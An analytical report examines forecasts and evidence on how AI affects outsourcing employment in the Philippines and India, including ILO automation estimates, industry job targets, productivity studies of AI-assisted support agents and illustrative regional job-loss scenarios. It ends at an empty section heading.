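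Forrester Research, a consultancy that Blinder cites, predicted that the United States would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015. Everest Group estimates that 5.7 to 6.2 million people worked in offshore services that year. If North American clients bought 37 to 41% of those services, as they did in 2022, about 2.1 to 2.5 million people worked for them. Forrester's forecast was probably too high, since not every offshore job replaces an American one, but it was much closer than Blinder's 29 to 38 million would have been as a forecast.

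### The ILO's 89%

In 2016 the ILO looked at the supplier side. It applied Frey and Osborne's automation scores to five Southeast Asian countries and put 89% of salaried workers in Philippine call centres and other BPO at high risk of automation within the next decade or two. The ILO's *ASEAN in Transformation*, a presentation from the same project, gives the results for each country and one of its key industries:

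| Country | Workers at high risk | Key industry | Salaried workers in that industry at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 70% | Garments | 86% |
| Cambodia | 57% | Garments | 88% |
| Indonesia | 56% | Retail | 85% |
| Philippines | 49% | BPO and call centres | 89% |
| Thailand | 44% | Motor vehicles | 73% |

The Philippines had the second-lowest national figure but the highest industry figure. But the ILO did not treat the percentages as a ranking of future job losses. Of the industries it studied, it thought workers were most at risk of displacement in textiles, clothing and footwear, even though Philippine call centres scored higher. It also expected technology to "change" many jobs rather than "replace" them. The ILO's bureau for employers ran the project, partly to provoke discussion about how to prepare for 2025. A figure like 89% provokes discussion, and it was repeated much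 more widely than the qualifications.

Employment in the Philippine IT-BPM industry kept growing:

| End of year | Workers | Average annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.85 million | – |
| 2016 | about 1.15 million | 11% |
| 2019 | about 1.3 million | 4% |
| 2021 | 1.44 million | 5% |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 8% |
| 2025 | 1.9 million | 4% |

The 2013 figure comes from a central bank survey and the others from the industry association. The figures for 2016 and 2019 are calculated from growth rates and targets in BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* (2019), so they may be off by a few tens of thousands. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026) gives the two most recent figures.

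These figures cover the whole industry, including software, animation and healthcare records, whereas the ILO's estimate was for BPO and call centres. But contact centres had 89% of the industry's employment in 2024, according to AMRO (the match with the ILO's percentage is a coincidence). That is about 1.6 million people, more than the entire industry employed in 2016, so growth in software and animation can't explain the increase.

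The ILO's estimate would be badly wrong as a forecast of job losses by 2025. It is harder to judge as an estimate of what machines could do, because an industry can automate some of its work and still hire. If clients bought 80% more service and machines did a tenth of the work, for example, employment would rise by 62%, close to the actual increase since 2016. Its period of "a decade or two" could also run until 2036, and the technology has changed greatly since the ILO made the estimate.

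Growth slowed sharply to 2% in 2017, and Everest Group named automation among the causes of slower hiring worldwide. That gives the ILO's forecast some support, but growth then recovered, and by 2024 the industry was adding more than 100,000 workers a year.

The ILO was right about which industry to watch, and Cucio and Hennig reached the same conclusion nine years later with a different method. The 89% figure was less certain. The OECD's task-based scores put customer services clerks at below-average risk, and the ILO's own newer index places 37.8% of Philippine clerical jobs in its highest exposure category, according to eTrade for all. Clerical jobs and call-centre jobs are different groups, but the estimates clearly depend heavily on the method.

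### The Philippine industry's own targets

IBPAP publishes a "roadmap" with job and revenue targets about every six years:

| Set in | For | Workers | Revenue | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2022 | 1.8 million | $39 billion | 1.5–1.6 million and $31–33 billion in 2022 |
| 2019 | 2022 | 1.42–1.57 million | $29–32 billion | 1.5–1.6 million and $31–33 billion in 2022 |
| 2022 | 2028 | 2.5 million | $59 billion | 1.9 million and $40 billion in 2025 |
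| 2026 | 2028 | 1.85–2.14 million | $43.3–50.5 billion | 1.9 million and $40 billion in 2025 |

While the ILO was warning about automation, the industry was planning to grow faster than it did. In July 2016, CCAP's *BPOs expected to add 1m direct jobs by 2022* (2016) reported that the industry hoped to create another million jobs in six years. The roadmap published later that year aimed for a total of 1.8 million by 2022, according to GMA News' *IT-BPM industry aspires to generate $39B in revenue by 2022*. That meant adding 650,000 workers to the existing 1.15 million, but the industry added roughly 350,000 to 450,000.

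Even the starting point seems to have been too optimistic. Customs Today's *Philippines IT-BPM to target $40B in revenues by 2022* (2016) reported that the industry expected to reach 1.3 million jobs by the end of 2016, about 150,000 more than the later growth rates imply. A change in what the association counted could explain some of the gap. Otherwise, the industry overestimated its year-end employment only months in advance.

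In 2019, after two slow years, IBPAP hired Everest Group to review the targets. BusinessWorld reports that the revised forecast lowered expected job growth from 8% a year to between 3 and 7%. The reasons given included automation, protectionism and Britain's departure from the European Union. This was the most accurate of the association's forecasts. Employment in 2022 was near the top of the new range, despite a pandemic that the forecast had not included. The forecast was easier to get right because it covered only three years and used a wide range.

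The association became much more ambitious again in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its new target was 1.1 million additional jobs, for a total of 2.5 million by 2028. Manila Bulletin's *IT-BPM aims for $59-B revenues* (2022) also describes two lower scenarios, one with 700,000 new jobs and one with 300,000 to 350,000. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, told reporters that the 700,000 scenario was the most realistic.

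The highest scenario got most of the attention. Gita-Carlos (2023) reports that business advisers briefed President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. the following August on the roadmap to 2.5 million workers. If the government planned office space or training places around that number, it was using the association's best case, which the association's president did not consider the most likely.

By 2024 the industry had more workers than the roadmap's baseline (Malaya, 2024), but revenue was growing by 7% a year instead of the planned 10.4%.

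In July 2026 IBPAP replaced the target with a range. *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports that Madrid cited the rapid adoption of AI, changes in how clients buy services, and stronger competition from other countries. The top of the range, 2.14 million, matches the middle scenario of 2022 (1.44 million plus 700,000), which Madrid had called the most realistic.

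The bottom of the range, 1.85 million, is more worrying because employment would be 50,000 lower than in 2025 and 140,000 lower than the 1.99 million the association expects in 2027. None of its earlier targets in the table allowed for a fall. Cruz reports that the low figure reflects government policies that could discourage investors, a shortage of skilled workers, poor infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business. It probably doesn't show what would happen to employment if American companies quickly handed their calls to AI.

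IBPAP has an interest in predicting growth. Its 2022 board included executives from Accenture, Infosys BPM and a JPMorgan service centre, and the head of a property consultancy, all businesses that benefit if investors and workers believe the industry is growing. The targets are also partly a bargaining position, because the roadmap asked the government for friendlier regulation and the association's chairman warned that without it the country might get only the lower scenarios. IBPAP (2026) announced the new range without mentioning the 2.5 million, and described the change as a shift "from capacity to capability". Because IBPAP has these interests, its decision to publish a scenario with fewer jobs is better evidence of trouble than the same scenario from a critic would be.

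### Contact centres and places outside Manila

The Contact Center Association of the Philippines (CCAP) publishes its own forecasts, which cover only part of the industry. BusinessMirror's *CCAP sees ‘high-level growth’ in contact center industry* (2022) reports that in the association's best case, contact centres would grow from 1.3 million workers to 2.3 million by 2028. In its other scenarios, they would add 600,000 or 300,000 jobs.

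The best case for contact centres added a million jobs, while the best case for the whole industry added 1.1 million. The two plans start from slightly different dates, but about nine-tenths of the growth the industry hoped for was in contact centres, the segment the ILO had singled out. AMRO's share implies that contact centres already had about 1.6 million workers in 2024. That would meet the lowest scenario four years early if the two organisations define the segment the same way.

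Contact centres could also lose many more jobs than a forecast for the whole industry shows. A fall to 1.85 million jobs in 2028 would be a net loss of 50,000 from the industry's 2025 level. If software, healthcare and other specialised services added 100,000 jobs over the same period, contact centres would have to lose 150,000.

The 2022 roadmap also included a target of locating 54% of the new jobs in the "countryside", which appears to mean anywhere outside Metro Manila, including large cities such as Cebu. Manila Bulletin's *The Philippines the digital experience capital of the world* (2022) explains that the percentage applies only to the additional 1.1 million jobs. About 576,000 people, 40% of the existing workforce, already worked outside Metro Manila. If the industry had met the target in full, about 1.17 million of its workers, or 46%, would have been outside Metro Manila.

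The industry may have met an earlier target for jobs outside Metro Manila, even though it missed the national one. The 2016 roadmap set a target of more than 500,000 jobs there by 2022, and news reports at the time support reading this as either total jobs or new jobs. The industry had reached that total by the end of 2021, but it cannot have come close to adding that many new jobs, because it added only about 290,000 in the whole country over those five years.

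IBPAP's announcement of the 2026 range has no figure for jobs outside the capital. With fewer new jobs overall, the provinces could lose much of the growth they were promised in the earlier plan, or firms might close expensive offices in Manila first. A mayor in a smaller city cannot tell from the new range which is more likely.

### India's two scenarios for 2031

India's government has published a forecast with a much wider range. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the government's policy think tank, gives two possible outcomes:

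| | 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, with successful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology workers | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service workers | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

Without new policies, India would therefore lose 20 to 25% of its technology jobs in eight years. The foreword overstates the possible gain by contrasting a loss of 1.5 million technology jobs with "up to 4 million new opportunities". Four million is the difference between the two scenarios, and the higher one, with 10 million jobs, would add only 2 to 2.5 million to the 2023 total.

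The range is so wide because NITI Aayog assumes that revenue in IT services will grow by 3 to 9% a year and that the price clients pay per worker will rise by 5 to 8%. Employment grows only if revenue rises faster than that price. Applied to the whole technology workforce, the worst combination of these rates would leave about 5.3 million jobs in 2031 and the best about 10.5 million. NITI Aayog does not say how likely either scenario is.

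These figures also include workers who don't serve foreign clients, such as technology staff at Indian banks and shops. Everest Group's estimates imply that about 3.4 to 3.8 million people in India worked in offshore services in 2022, well under half of the 9.5 to 10.5 million in NITI Aayog's two categories. If domestic companies hired enough programmers, India could reach 10 million technology jobs while its export industry shrank.

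NITI Aayog prepared the roadmap with the consultancy BCG and NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade body. Its expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and the call-centre company Teleperformance. The main recommendation is a national "AI Talent Mission" to train workers, which NITI Aayog justifies by the gap between the scenarios. This makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove, because its supporters can blame job losses on government inaction and credit the mission for job gains. But some of the threats NITI Aayog lists, such as geopolitical instability and AI companies in client countries, would remain however well India trained its workers.

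NITI Aayog's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, has expressed more confidence than is expressed in the roadmap. At the launch of another NITI Aayog plan, he called AI "not a job destroyer but a job enhancer", according to People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them, and boost India’s GDP*.

The roadmap also cites NASSCOM's own forecast that demand for AI workers in India would rise from 800,000–850,000 in 2024 to more than 1.25 million in 2026. This forecast covers demand for a skill and does not measure net job creation. A company that retrains 1,000 testers as AI engineers and dismisses another 1,000 adds to the demand for AI workers while employing fewer people.

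In its optimistic scenario, NITI Aayog projects that customer service jobs could grow by at least 24%, even though it believes that current AI can already replace a first-line technical support agent. It expects much of this growth to come from software that translates speech or changes a speaker's accent as they talk, which would let Indian workers take calls that companies now handle in or near their own countries.

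The same software could also help Indian firms compete for work now done in Manila. The Philippine roadmap lists a neutral accent as one reason North American companies buy so much from the country. If accent software removes that advantage, some of the customer service jobs in India's optimistic scenario could come from the Philippines. The two countries' optimistic scenarios may therefore not both be possible, and adding them together could count the same contracts twice.

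## What AI has done so far to outsourcing work

Philippine outsourcing companies kept adding workers after ChatGPT's release, but nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without AI. To estimate AI's effect, researchers have to compare workers, occupations or companies that it affected to different degrees. The best comparison so far covers customer-support agents, most of them outside the United States, but it measures their productivity, not their employment.

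### An AI assistant for customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, but 89% of the agents worked in other countries, mainly the Philippines. Some agents worked for the software company and others for its outsourcing contractors. The company gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents.

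The company could not give everyone the assistant at once. Only two people ran the three-hour training sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of users. Managers also tried to send members of the same team to different sessions, so that customers would not have to wait. In an average team, 5% of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare colleagues who did the same job in the same month with and without it. In simplified form, they estimated:

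issues resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × (1 with the assistant, 0 without)

The first three terms adjust for differences between strong and weak agents, busy periods such as tax season, and agents' improvement with time in the job. β is the effect of the assistant. A simpler comparison, adjusted only for time and location, suggested a gain of 24%. The full model estimates a gain of 15%, from 1.97 issues an hour to 2.27.

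Agents finished each chat about 9% faster and handled more chats at once. Their success rate and customers' satisfaction hardly changed. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained the most, about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

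Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the estimate. To check this, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used the date the assistant first reached an agent's team instead of the date the agent got it. The effect on chats per hour was almost the same, and the effect on issues resolved was larger. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, although they could not identify its control group and had to use other agents for comparison.

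*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found that AI shortened customer chats and raised ratings but did not detectably reduce how often customers had to try again. It also found signs that the AI disrupted the work of top agents.

### Why higher productivity can add or remove jobs

If each agent resolves 15% more issues, a provider can do the same work with 1 / 1.15, or 87%, of its staff. A team of 1,000 could shrink to 870. If the provider passes the whole saving on to its clients and the AI costs nothing, the price per issue falls by 13%. The effect on jobs then depends on how much more service clients buy:

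| Increase in issues that clients pay for | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 870 |
| 5% | 913 |
| 15% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 1,130 |

Clients might buy more support because it is now cheap enough to offer to customers who used to get none, or because they are moving work from Ohio to Manila. But the AI assistant also improved agents' English, especially outside the United States, and it helped beginners most, so a country with little outsourcing experience could use it to compete with Manila.

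The study can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth, because the researchers had no data on wages, hiring or the company's overall demand for labour. They suggest that firms might hire more beginners or develop AI that replaces them. The assistant dates from 2020 and only suggested replies. AI agents that handle whole conversations could have a very different effect on jobs.

A provider can also shrink without dismissing anyone. About 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, according to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cite. A team of 1,000 would have to hire 600 people a year to stay the same size, and it could fall to 870 in less than three months if it stopped hiring.

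A benefit to existing workers can make it harder for new ones to get hired. Agents with the assistant were less likely to quit, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. If annual turnover on a team of 1,000 fell from 60% to 50%, the team would hire 500 people a year instead of 600, while its headcount stayed the same.

### Job adverts in South Asia

Slower hiring should show up in job adverts before total employment. The World Bank (2025) compared online adverts across occupations in South Asia before and after ChatGPT's release. It found that adverts for jobs highly exposed to AI fell relative to those for less exposed jobs mainly where AI was likely to replace the worker, as in call centres, accounting and software development. Adverts for lawyers and teachers, whom AI was more likely to assist, followed about the same trend as those for less exposed jobs.

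The World Bank reports that demand for call-centre agents, measured by job adverts, fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators. Because the figure is relative, adverts for both jobs could have grown. The World Bank probably derived it from the general relationship between AI exposure and job adverts, not from a separate count of call-centre adverts.

The World Bank writes that business services jobs "grew 35 percent slower" than other jobs after ChatGPT's release, which is easy to misread as a change in employment. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) presents what appears to be the same estimate, and its note on method shows that the estimate measures job adverts. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff normally hires 200 people a year. If it hires 35% fewer, it has 70 fewer workers after a year than it otherwise would, a difference of 7%.

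India's exports of computer services kept rising over the same period. The World Bank takes this as early evidence that AI has made these firms more productive. That seems plausible for software companies, but the export figures are weak evidence about call centres. The World Bank also warns that India could lose the work altogether if foreign clients automate it themselves.

Other events could explain part of the fall in adverts. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Jobs* that revenue growth at India's listed IT companies fell from double digits during the pandemic to single digits in 2023–24. These companies would probably have slowed their hiring soon after ChatGPT's release even if nobody had used it.

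American studies have struggled with the same problem. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published in Liberty Street Economics, tested whether adverts for exposed occupations had fallen more than others. The gap had opened before 2022 and showed no clear break when ChatGPT came out, according to Outsource Accelerator's *ChatGPT didn’t trigger the hiring slowdown, NY Fed study says*. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso's *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (2026) used adverts from the same data company but found a fall of about 8.6% in the most exposed occupations. It compared adverts within the same city, industry and month, which removes more of the other possible causes. The World Bank's comparison does not adjust for industry, so its estimates could include some of the effect of the IT boom ending.

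A worldwide analysis of job adverts is less alarming. Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu studied 77.8 million adverts from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. LinkUp, which supplied the data, summarises their result in *Measuring the AI Hiring Shift* as a change more in what firms hire for than in how much they hire. But a worldwide average could stay flat while adverts collapsed in a country that specialises in one kind of office work.

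The largest measured fall is in freelance work, which the World Bank's job adverts don't cover. Betai and Chen found a 39% drop in outsourced positions on an online marketplace, much larger than all the estimates for ordinary jobs except the one of 35%. Freelancers also aren't on outsourcing providers' payrolls, so the industry's headcount can rise while they lose most of their clients.

### What companies report

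Between November 2025 and January 2026, Mishra and colleagues also surveyed managers at IT firms in ten Indian cities, including outsourcing providers and the service centres of foreign companies. Of the 651 respondents, about 65% said AI had reduced their hiring, and 24% said it had increased it.

| Employment over the previous two years | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 55% of firms | 35% of firms |
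| Middle level | 25% of firms | 42% of firms |

At senior level, 82% reported no change. National data suggest that total employment in the sector still grew, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of large-scale job losses. That conclusion is fair, but their survey mostly asked about the direction of change, not its size, so it cannot show how many entry-level jobs disappeared. OpenAI supported the study and helped to conceive it, which is a reason for some caution about its reassuring conclusion. There is less reason for caution about the finding that most firms had cut hiring, because that finding reflects poorly on AI.

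The survey partly contradicts the World Bank's results. Managers said demand for software developers had risen, whereas the World Bank found adverts for them had fallen relative to other jobs. Both found the weakest demand at entry level. Asked which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents mentioned data entry and back-office processing 227 times and customer support 60 times. Perhaps few of the firms did much customer support, so the lower count is weak evidence that call centres are safer.

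Evidence from companies in the Philippines comes mostly from interviews. For the World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) interviewed 20 workers and representatives of 40 firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. AI was already handling simple tasks such as password resets. Firms described the resulting displacement as modest, though it seemed to affect mainly junior and lower-skilled workers. The Philippine industry association helped arrange the data collection, and managers have little reason to tell an outside researcher about job losses.

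Neither these interviews nor the South Asian studies cover suppliers in Africa or Latin America. Suppliers there may be smaller and have less money to build their own AI systems, which Bjurman Bergman and Wang found to be a disadvantage.

### Paying for results instead of hours

AI can also change how providers charge. *The Philippine Paradox*, a report from the outsourcing trade publication Nearshore Americas, reports that clients increasingly pay for outcomes instead of hours of labour.

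Suppose a client needs 100,000 issues resolved a month. The provider's agents resolve two an hour and it charges $12 an hour, so the client pays $600,000 for 50,000 hours. If AI makes the agents 15% more productive, they need only about 43,500 hours, and the provider loses $78,000 a month in revenue. If the contract instead pays $6 for each resolved issue, the provider still receives $600,000 but pays wages for about 6,500 fewer hours. The provider therefore has a reason to automate as fast as it can when it is paid per issue, but to adopt AI slowly when it is paid by the hour.

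If this change were already widespread, revenue should be growing much faster than employment. So far it isn't:

| Philippine industry | Revenue growth | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The gap was smaller in 2025 than in 2023 according to Nearshore Americas' own figures, although it describes the gap as widening in 2025. Revenue per worker rose by less than 1% in both years, which was below inflation. The forecast increase for 2026 is larger, but still only about 1.6%. Productivity could have risen more than revenue per worker if providers used the gain to cut their prices.

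Companies have also announced new sites. Concentrix, a customer-service company, expects to create 4,000 jobs in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare plans to double its Philippine workforce to 5,000. The contact-centre association credits AI with part of the sector's growth in 2025, according to Quiambao (2026), *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*. The association may be right, but growth while companies were adopting AI doesn't show that AI caused it. Companies also usually publicise the sites they open but not the teams they cut, so their announcements are a one-sided record.

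### Floating status

Philippine companies can quietly cut a team by putting workers on "floating status", which suspends them without pay for up to six months but doesn't formally end their employment. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes these workers as still on the payroll. A company's headcount could therefore include people with no work or pay, and a count of layoffs would leave them out.

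The Indian company Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status in late 2025, allegedly for poor performance. The American company TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500 call-centre workers in Cebu, Iloilo and elsewhere. Dozens of former TTEC employees complained to the labour department that they had lost their jobs because the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. Verizon may have replaced the agents with AI, moved the work to another provider or needed less of it. Nearshore Americas' account of the complaint gives no reason to favour AI over the other two explanations.

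The union network BIEN Pilipinas does blame AI. It told Guanzon it had documented plans to introduce AI that led to floating status, and that both voice and non-voice work had suffered. Its claim deserves investigation, but the network is campaigning for a law against floating status, and the report gives no number of affected workers. ICT Davao, a local industry body, argues instead that workers who know how to use AI will get better jobs, but it gives no numbers either.

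The Wipro and TTEC cases together involve about 1,900 people, or 0.1% of the industry's workforce. Ten times as many would still be only 1%, well below the industry's growth in 2025. Floating status can hide serious hardship, but it would turn that growth into a decline only if it were far more common than the reported cases suggest.

The local effects could be much larger. Genpact has just opened a site in Bohol, while TTEC workers in Iloilo have lost their income. In a national total, the 4,000 jobs in Quezon City would more than offset the reported TTEC cases, but a worker in Iloilo would have to move to another island to take one of those jobs.

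### Other reasons to lose outsourcing work

American politics also threatens outsourcing work. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points to two US measures that would discourage offshoring: the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to bring call-centre work back to the US. Punongbayan suggests that clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rules take effect. By June, Filipino and Indian companies were preparing to fight the plans, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026).

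Restrictions and AI could also reinforce each other. Suppose AI would cost a client less than a team in Ohio but more than one in Manila. If a law meant to create American jobs made it impractical to use the Manila team, the client would replace that team with AI instead of hiring in Ohio. Both the law and AI would have caused the job losses in Manila.

Competition from new suppliers is another possible cause, and so is the growth of centres that foreign companies run for themselves. These centres have created more than 20,000 jobs in the Philippines, according to Nearshore Americas. If a bank moves 500 jobs from a Manila provider to its own Manila office, the provider shrinks but the city doesn't. Looking at where work disappears would help to separate these causes:

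| Main cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| AI | Less human work for clients in many countries, with no matching gain elsewhere |
| US restrictions | Less work for American clients, but not for British or Australian ones |
| New competitors | Similar jobs growing in another supplier country |
| Clients' own centres | Similar jobs growing in the same country, outside the providers |

AI and trade restrictions will overlap as causes of slower hiring. The World Bank's April 2026 update found slower hiring at multinational affiliates and at firms in global supply chains, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. Those firms work closely with foreign clients, so they are more exposed than most to both the clients' AI plans and trade restrictions.

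### Is the industry adapting, or is the effect delayed?

Outsourcing may still be growing because companies are adapting. AI has helped the agents who use it, clients are still buying, and providers are moving into more specialised work such as healthcare administration. The Straits Times commentary adds that the industry's lower jobs target for 2028 looks partly like a correction of an unrealistic earlier target. Reaching the earlier target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025.

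The other reading is that most of the effect hasn't happened yet. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, came into wide use only recently. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models. Agents' share of the text processed through the service rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. Agents process far more text per request than chatbots, so their share of requests is smaller, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Still, an increase this large means that outsourcing figures for 2025 mostly cover the period before clients had much experience with agents.

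Borri and colleagues also found early signs of an effect on American companies. They estimated each company's exposure from how its share price moved when the use of agents grew. After Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent in September 2025, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job adverts over the next six months, with the difference concentrated in non-senior jobs. The study covers the companies' own vacancies, not their contracts abroad. A company that needs fewer junior staff in Ohio may also need fewer in Manila, or it may send the remaining work there to save money.

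Investors seem to expect AI to hurt outsourcing firms. Bjurman Bergman and Wang conclude that share prices point to a profound effect on those in the Philippines. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a provider that cuts its prices to keep its clients could lose most of its profits while keeping most of its staff.

The evidence up to 2025 fits adaptation better, at least for people who already had jobs. It is much less reassuring about new entrants, and job losses may only have been delayed, because contracts take time to expire. A client that signed a three-year contract in early 2025 may not decide whether to renew it until 2028, when it will compare its human agents in Manila with AI systems three years newer.

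## Working out a forecast for an outsourcing economy

A forecaster can work out how many outsourcing jobs the Philippines would have under different assumptions, and roughly how each region would fare, even though nobody knows yet which contracts clients will renew in 2028. The results below illustrate those assumptions and are not predictions.

### Revenue and revenue per worker

The calculation starts from an identity:

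employment = revenue / revenue per worker

Employment growth roughly equals revenue growth minus growth in revenue per worker. If foreign clients spend 5% more and revenue per worker rises by 3%, employment grows by about 2%.

IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) gives revenue of $40.3 billion and 1.89 million workers for 2025, or about $21,300 per worker. Revenue per worker was $19,900 in 2016, so it grew by only 0.8% a year, and nearly all of the industry's growth came from adding workers.

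| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | $58.9 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, top of the 2026 range | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, bottom of the 2026 range | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The top of IBPAP's new range is 14% below its old target for both revenue and employment. The downgrade therefore assumes weaker demand and almost no extra revenue per worker from AI, although the old target predates ChatGPT. The new range also covers very little uncertainty about productivity, because revenue per worker is only 1% higher at the top than at the bottom, while total revenue is 17% higher.

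IBPAP's lowest scenario in 2022, however, had revenue of $38.5 billion and 1.8 million workers, or $21,400 per worker, and its new lowest scenario has 9% more per worker. IBPAP may have allowed for some gain from AI, or it may just have used a similar figure for revenue per worker across the whole range.

Either end of the range requires revenue per worker to grow by more than 3% a year, about four times as fast as before. Some of this growth could be ordinary inflation, and some could come from a shift from contact-centre and business-process work, which brings in $20,100 per worker, to IT services, which bring in $33,300. But IT's share of jobs would have to rise from 10% to about 25% in three years for that shift alone to raise revenue per worker to $23,400.

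Revenue per worker is also a poor measure of what AI does, because it depends on prices:

revenue = price × amount of work

revenue per worker = price × output per worker

employment = amount of work / output per worker

Suppose AI makes agents 15% more productive, as the assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study did, and competition forces providers to cut their prices by 13%. Revenue per worker stays the same. If clients buy the same amount of service, revenue and employment both fall by 13%, and a forecaster looking only at the totals would blame weak demand. IBPAP's figures show only that it does not expect AI to raise revenue per worker much above what it expected in 2022, so they don't rule out job losses from AI.

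### If revenue per worker rises faster

The next table combines the two revenue figures for 2028 with four growth rates for revenue per worker.

| Annual growth in revenue per worker | Revenue per worker in 2028 | Workers if revenue is $43.3 billion | Workers if revenue is $50.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $22,000 | 1.97 million | 2.30 million |
| 3% | $23,300 | 1.86 million | 2.17 million |
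| 6% | $25,400 | 1.70 million | 1.99 million |
| 12.6% | $30,500 | 1.42 million | 1.66 million |

The last rate comes from a hypothetical case described by Jack Madrid, then IBPAP's president, in which 70 people do work that used to take 100. *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026), in the Chinese-language Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报, reported his remark. If that happened across the industry by 2028, employment would fall even with the higher revenue. The industry would keep all 1.89 million workers only if clients spent about $57.6 billion at today's prices, almost as much as the target IBPAP has just abandoned.

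A rate of 6% is less extreme than it looks. A single 15% gain in productivity, spread over three years at constant prices, equals 4.8% a year. IBPAP's forecasts for 2027 imply that revenue per worker will grow by 3.7% that year. At 6%, the industry would lose about 185,000 jobs by 2028 if demand is weak and gain about 100,000 if it is strong.

Revenue and productivity also affect each other. If AI makes Philippine services cheaper, clients may buy more of them, so weak revenue and rapid productivity growth are less likely to occur together. But if a client uses AI to do the work itself, the provider loses the revenue without becoming any more productive.

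Demand could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. North American clients buy 65 to 70% of the industry's services, according to IBPAP. If new US restrictions cut their purchases by 10%, the industry would lose roughly $2.7 billion in revenue and, at current revenue per worker, almost 130,000 jobs.

### Dividing the loss among regions

Data on the location, and even the number, of these jobs are poor. The Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025) identifies the government's annual business survey as the closest official measure of the industry. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023) found 849,058 IT-BPM workers, while IBPAP counts 1.45 million for the same year. The official survey shows employment rising by 0.7% in 2022, as The Manila Times (2025)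 reported, while IBPAP's figures show a rise of about 8%.

The two sources do give the same revenue per worker, roughly $20,300 at the 2021 exchange rate of about 49 pesos to the dollar. The percentage changes in the scenarios are therefore more reliable than the number of jobs.

The survey produces estimates for regions, not cities. A member of the public asked the Philippine Statistics Authority (2024) how many BPO workers there were in Region 2, in the north of the country, or in its province of Isabela, and the agency replied with links to its general publications.

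The best regional substitute is employment in administrative and support services, from the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry (ASPBI)*. Call centres account for 56% of these jobs, and much of the rest is temporary agency work and private security. The table takes the 185,000 jobs lost in the scenario with weak demand and 6% growth in revenue per worker, and divides them among the regions by their share of this employment.

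| Region | Share of support-service jobs | Illustrative BPO job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Metro Manila | 57.3% | 106,000 |
| Central Visayas (includes Cebu) | 13.9% | 25,700 |
| CALABARZON (south of Manila) | 6.9% | 12,800 |
| All other regions | 21.9% | 40,500 |

*CV total employment decline in 2022* (Villa, 2024) reports that Central Visayas had 639,767 workers in the 2021 survey, so the region's loss would equal about 4% of them. That percentage is probably too high, because it combines IBPAP's larger headcount with an official total that leaves out many small businesses.

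IBPAP's own figures put more of the jobs in the capital. Manila Bulletin's *Provinces now account for 30% of BPO jobs* (2022) reports that 29% of the industry's workers, or about 420,000 people, were outside Metro Manila at the end of 2021. IBPAP's 2022 roadmap puts 70 to 75% of the jobs in Metro Manila. By these figures, the industry was still short of its 2022 target of 500,000 jobs outside the capital. If Metro Manila has 70% of the jobs, it loses 130,000 jobs in this scenario instead of 106,000.

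### Why an average fails a small city

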